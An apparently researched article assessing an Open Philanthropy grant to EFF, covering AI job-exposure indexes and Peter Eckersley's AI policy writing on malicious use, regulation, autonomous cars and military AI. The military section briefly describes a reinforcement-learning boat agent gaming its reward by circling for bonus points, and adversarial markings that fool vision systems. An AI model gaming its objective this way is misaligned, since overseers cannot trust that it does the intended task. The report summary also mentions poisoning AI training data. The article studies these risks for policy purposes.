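The AIOE describes jobs by general abilities, which are only a coarse guide to what people do at work. Two occupations can both require written comprehension even though one involves drafting contracts and the other checking deliveries. In the 2023 version, concierges score slightly higher than computer programmers (1.071 against 1.025), which is hard to reconcile with how much AI now helps with programming.

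Newer indexes mostly rate tasks instead of abilities. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) call the index by Eloundou and colleagues the dominant benchmark. It rates tasks by whether a language model, alone or with added software, could halve the time they take without lowering quality. The O*NET version that Mouchel and colleagues used has 18,796 occupation-task pairs, so rating tasks can pick up differences that are missed by rating only 52 abilities.

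Indexes based on task ratings also depend on arbitrary choices. The Eloundou index by default gives half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with further software. Mouchel and colleagues found that their own index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the benchmark depending on the size of this credit, and argue that no data can settle how large it should be. The AIOE's equal weights are similarly arbitrary. Felten and colleagues acknowledged that some of their applications overlap, such as image recognition and answering questions about images, and that they had ignored interactions between applications.

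Georgieff and Hyee also pointed out that the gig workers were not necessarily AI experts, and that an index built from abilities measures where firms could use AI, not where they do. Felten, Raj and Seamans, who created the AIOE, had acknowledged the second limit. They wrote that the index does not measure how easily AI could replace an occupation, and that they took no position on whether AI would help workers or displace them.

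### How the index has performed

The AIOE correlates strongly with newer measures. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.833 between the AIOE and a measure of exposure to large language models. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) compared the AIOE with a score for AI agents, which carry out whole workflows, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 across 193 occupations. The two scores differed most for work that needs physical presence or personal contact. Postal clerks ranked 16th on the AIOE but 159th on the agent score, and travel agents ranked 64th and 175th.

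Agreement between indexes is limited evidence, though, because they may all reflect the same broad divide between office and manual work. Comparing the scores with what workers do is a better test. Dominski, Boes and Lee made this comparison in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), using a US survey of whether workers used generative AI in their jobs. Across 141 occupations, the language-modelling version of the AIOE had a correlation of 0.70 with reported use, so it accounted for roughly half of the variation. The Eloundou index had a correlation of 0.73. The AIOE's result is good for an index whose matrix came from a survey of gig workers carried out before ChatGPT existed. In the same data, 81% of computer programmers reported using generative AI, which the 2017 zeros had missed.

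Part of the correlation may still reflect office work in general. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the Felten measure had a correlation of 0.54 with wages, twice that of an index Michael Webb built from patents. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested a different exposure index on 5,762 workers. Controlling for the workers' use of three other workplace technologies reduced the link between exposure and AI use by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149. The AIOE may well have the same weakness.

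The evidence on jobs is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) applied the earlier Felten measure to US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, about the gap between finance and mining, posted 15% more AI vacancies but hired fewer people for other jobs. The result for other jobs held in every specification with the Felten measure and in most with Webb's, but not with a third index. The researchers detected no effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. Georgieff and Hyee likewise found no clear overall relationship between exposure and job growth in 23 OECD countries from 2012 to 2019, although more exposure went with faster job growth in occupations that used computers heavily.

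Those results predate ChatGPT. For the years since, Dominski and colleagues found no significant change in total employment in the occupations where exposure had risen most, but the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure. They used their own measure, which tracks how exposure changes as AI improves, whereas the AIOE gives each occupation one fixed score.

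*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tracked unemployment risk month by month and found that exposed occupations were already weakening before ChatGPT's release. The pattern was the same with four sets of scores, including the Felten measure. Job losses in high-scoring occupations therefore do not establish that AI was the cause.

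## EFF's AI policy work during and after the grant

Open Philanthropy made the grant for preliminary work on what it called "policy-relevant questions related to progress in artificial intelligence". That description covers nearly everything Eckersley wrote about AI at EFF over the next two years, but he credited Open Philanthropy only in the notebook. One of his other AI publications from those years names a different funder, and the rest name none. Some of the $199,000 may have paid for his time on them, but neither EFF nor Open Philanthropy has said so, and they can't be counted as products of the grant just because they date from the same period.

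### The report on malicious use

In February 2018, EFF co-released *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018).

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on February 19 and 20, 2017, three months after the award. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. The 36 listed participants included Eckersley and Helen Toner, the Open Philanthropy research analyst who had taken part in the 2016 conversation with him. On the first day they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for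 the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so readers can't tell which ideas were Eckersley's.

The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Toner, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, fourth and Eckersley fifth. They credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, with supporting the work "in part", and did not say who paid for the rest. Toner's authorship doesn't show that the EFF grant paid for Eckersley's share of the work.

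The report includes a set of invented scenarios, which fits the word "scenarios" in the grant's title. In one, an attacker hides a bomb in a cleaning robot. The robot follows a ministry's own robots into the building, cleans alongside them, and heads for the finance minister when it recognises her.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Much of their argument rests on a tradeoff attackers face between scale and effectiveness. A spear-phishing message, for example, is a fraudulent message tailored to its victim, often sent in the name of a friend or colleague. It works better than mass-produced fraud, but somebody has to choose the target, research their contacts and write something believable. If AI does this work, attackers can send tailored messages in bulk, and people who lack the skill or don't even know the victim's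 language can send them too. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make many existing attacks cheaper in this way. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

They divided the threats into three domains:

- Digital security covered automated hacking and phishing, imitation of people's voices, and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data they learn from.
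- Physical security covered attacks with drones and other machines, including swarms too large for people to steer by hand, and tricks that make self-driving cars crash.
- Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The authors were most concerned about authoritarian states, but thought that these methods could also damage public debate in democracies.

Their four main recommendations were that:

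1. policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse
2. AI researchers and engineers should let the risk of misuse influence their priorities, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm
3. the field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security
4. more kinds of people and experts should join the discussion.

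Few people would object to any of these. Cussins explained that they were meant to point to areas for further investigation, not as specific policy proposals. The more contentious ideas were in the research agenda, which suggested assessing the risks of some AI work before publishing it, and giving outsiders access to a system through a central provider instead of releasing it. The field routinely published its methods and code, so both would have been a departure. Eckersley had raised a similar question about openness with Open Philanthropy in 2016. The authors acknowledged that they still disagreed about many things.

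The report's first graph is the ImageNet chart from EFF's notebook, retrieved on August 25, 2017. The report uses it to show that the best systems had overtaken the human benchmark of 95% accuracy. It also cites Eckersley and Nasser's project among recent efforts to track AI performance. The grant thus has a documented but small connection to the report. Brundage and colleagues added a caution that also applies to the notebook: tasks often become popular with researchers because they are tractable, so rapid progress on them may mean less than it seems to.

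In its short post about the release, EFF focused on one particular concern, how AI would interact with insecure computers. It argued that computers were a poor platform for important machine learning systems because they were "inherently insecure", and that AI might in turn affect computer security. EFF did not discuss the four recommendations in the post.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, says on its page for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that hundreds of news providers covered the report. The page also lists praise from Rory Stewart, a UK justice minister, and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Centre has a stake in the report, and the coverage and praise it cites are not evidence that the report changed policy.

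### Evidence to the House of Lords

EFF had already given its views on AI regulation to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament. On September 6, 2017, *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Eckersley, Gillula and Williams, 2017) answered the committee's call for evidence. It described EFF as "member-supported" and did not credit Open Philanthropy.

They cited the notebook as evidence that AI was making "rapid advances on a very wide range of problems". This was a generous reading, since more than half of the notebook's problems had no test. They stressed that forecasts were highly uncertain, but saw some possibility of "drastically transformative" AI within 10 to 30 years. They thought this was already a reason to spend more on secure computing.

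Most of the submission dealt with systems already in use. On surveillance, Eckersley and colleagues argued that East Germany had needed one informant for every 6.5 citizens to watch its population closely, whereas machine learning could analyse the data without that labour. They concluded that algorithms should have access to a person's data only with that person's consent and control, or with a proper warrant.

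They also explained how omitted variable bias can make a system discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose a program has to predict students' performance but has no information about their intelligence, persistence or support. It may learn to use their postal codes instead, and so underrate able students from poor areas.

They thought most aspects of AI were too speculative to regulate and supported regulation in only a few areas. They considered racial, gender and other bias serious enough that lawmakers should consider requiring organisations to measure and report it when a system's decisions significantly affect people's lives. Because definitions of fairness conflict, an organisation might have to choose one, justify it and report how far its system fell short. They wanted systems used by governments or for financial decisions to be completely transparent, with public access to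 the algorithms and training data and regular published audits. For search engines and news feeds, they thought it might be enough to let outsiders test for discrimination without seeing the code.

Eckersley and colleagues warned against rules that target particular AI techniques. They said the well-demonstrated harms came mostly from fairly simple statistical models, which a law about neural networks would not cover. This suggests EFF was a fairly safe choice for a funder worried about premature regulation.

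### Self-driving cars

In March 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Later that month, EFF's *Some Easy Things We Could Do to Make All Autonomous Cars Safer* proposed that companies adopt procedures for responding to such incidents, including sharing data about them. If Uber gave its competitors the sensor data from the crash, they could test their own cars in the same situation. Eckersley lists the post among his AI work, and it names no funder.

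EFF wanted companies to share at least the sensor data from just before an accident or a near miss, such as when the safety driver had to take over. It did not recommend sharing everything the cars recorded, because it doubted that anyone could reliably anonymise so much data. It also objected to blaming safety drivers, since decades of research show that people are bad at paying constant attention when they have nothing to do.

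EFF did not propose a law requiring companies to share data, even though it argued that those racing to build the first fully autonomous car had little incentive to do so. A voluntary scheme seems unlikely to lead to much sharing. But the post did address a real shortage of information, since the notebook had no results for obstacle detection by self-driving cars.

### Google and Project Maven

Eckersley next wrote about military AI. Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees were protesting against their company's part in it, and Eckersley responded in a post on April 5, 2018. EFF understood from the public record that the software would flag people and objects for human review, which could in some cases lead to missile strikes.

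In the post, EFF did not tell companies to refuse all military work, but it listed questions for them to ask first. These included whether countries could agree on binding limits for military AI, and whether there was a process for studying the risks to safety and international stability before and after deployment. EFF also wanted companies to ask whether the military agency would promise not to use the technology in autonomous offensive weapons, and whether an independent board could veto parts of the project and make problems public. EFF was "deeply worried" that Google's arrangement lacked such safeguards.

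In June, Google said it would not continue the work after its contract ended, and published a set of AI principles. EFF's *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles?* (2018) called them promising and, with caveats, recommended that other companies consider something similar. It mainly criticized Google for not committing to independent review, which meant the public would have to trust the company's internal processes. EFF also thought Google should try to avoid building AI surveillance systems altogether. Neither post names a funder.

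In early 2025, EFF criticised Google for removing from its principles the commitments not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance. Google later made an AI deal with the Pentagon, and the staff protest was weaker than in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, according to a Google DeepMind researcher, an open letter had about a thousand signatures. The reversal supports EFF's doubts about letting a company police itself, though independent review might not have stopped Google from rewriting its principles.

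### Advice for militaries

Eckersley made a fuller argument in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, published in August 2018. EFF wanted to reach military planners and defence contractors, who might find Silicon Valley's objections hard to understand, so he appealed largely to their own interests. He argued that AI that fails unpredictably is a poor weapon. He cited the notebook as a survey of where machines already outperformed people, but did not name a funder.

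He began with the weaknesses of individual systems. Researchers had put markings on a model turtle that made computer vision systems identify it as a rifle, and an enemy could use similar tricks. Image classifiers also behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and usually could not detect that the inputs were unfamiliar. Hacking made this worse because machines of the same type share code, so somebody who found a way to take over one drone might be able to take over all of them.

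Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also had problems. In a boat-racing game, one system went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Eckersley pointed out that battlefields lack the fixed rules that games have.

He thought the greatest danger came from many systems interacting. If rival countries automate how they detect and respond to threats, each side's systems will react to the other's, and nobody can fully model the combined result. A conflict could start or grow without anyone choosing it. Brundage and colleagues had called this kind of risk real and urgent, but left it out of their report because it doesn't require a malicious actor.

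Eckersley drew his evidence from other fields. In 2010, one trader's actions, interacting with much larger automated trading systems, helped cause a trillion-dollar stock market crash. In 2016, malware on cameras and home routers caused outages of about two hours at PayPal, GitHub and many other services. Markets and networks can usually recover from such failures, but the damage from a missile strike is permanent. These examples show that connected automated systems can fail suddenly, but they don't show how likely weapons are to do so. Eckersley noted that militaries had for decades used weapons with limited automatic responses, but he expected AI to make failures more likely and harder to understand.

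He thought keeping a human in charge was only a partial solution, because people may make choices that an algorithm has already shaped. He wanted rival militaries to discuss these risks while they were still designing their systems. The US and Russia already had a memorandum on missile launches, but he thought operating procedures agreed after deployment would not be enough for AI.

In the meantime, he recommended using AI for logistics, maintenance and cyber defence, outside the "kill chain" that leads from finding a target to attacking it. He also recommended that militaries fund research on making AI predictable and publish the results, even where rivals would benefit. He argued that in peacetime the US would be worse off if Russia deployed autonomous weapons that reacted in unexpected ways.

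A military planner could object that restraint is risky if a rival does not show any. Eckersley answered that talks were in every side's long-term interest. He called cooperation a "dominant equilibrium", a term from game theory, but did not demonstrate that it was one. He also accepted that countries would be tempted to keep their safety research secret and race each other, which suggests that cooperation would be harder to sustain than the term implies.

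The paper reached some of its intended readers through the trade press. Defense One summarised it for a defence audience in *How DOD should plan for AI* (2018), and ITPro put its escalation argument in the headline *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*.

### Eckersley's later work

Eckersley left EFF to become the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies. There he continued his work on algorithmic bias, with a report on the risk scores that US criminal courts use, and on safety tests, with SafeLife. According to his own *About Peter Eckersley*, he was later a visiting fellow at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit working on AI and the future of capitalism. The 2016 grant was to EFF, so it did not cover his work for these other organisations. He died in September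 2022.
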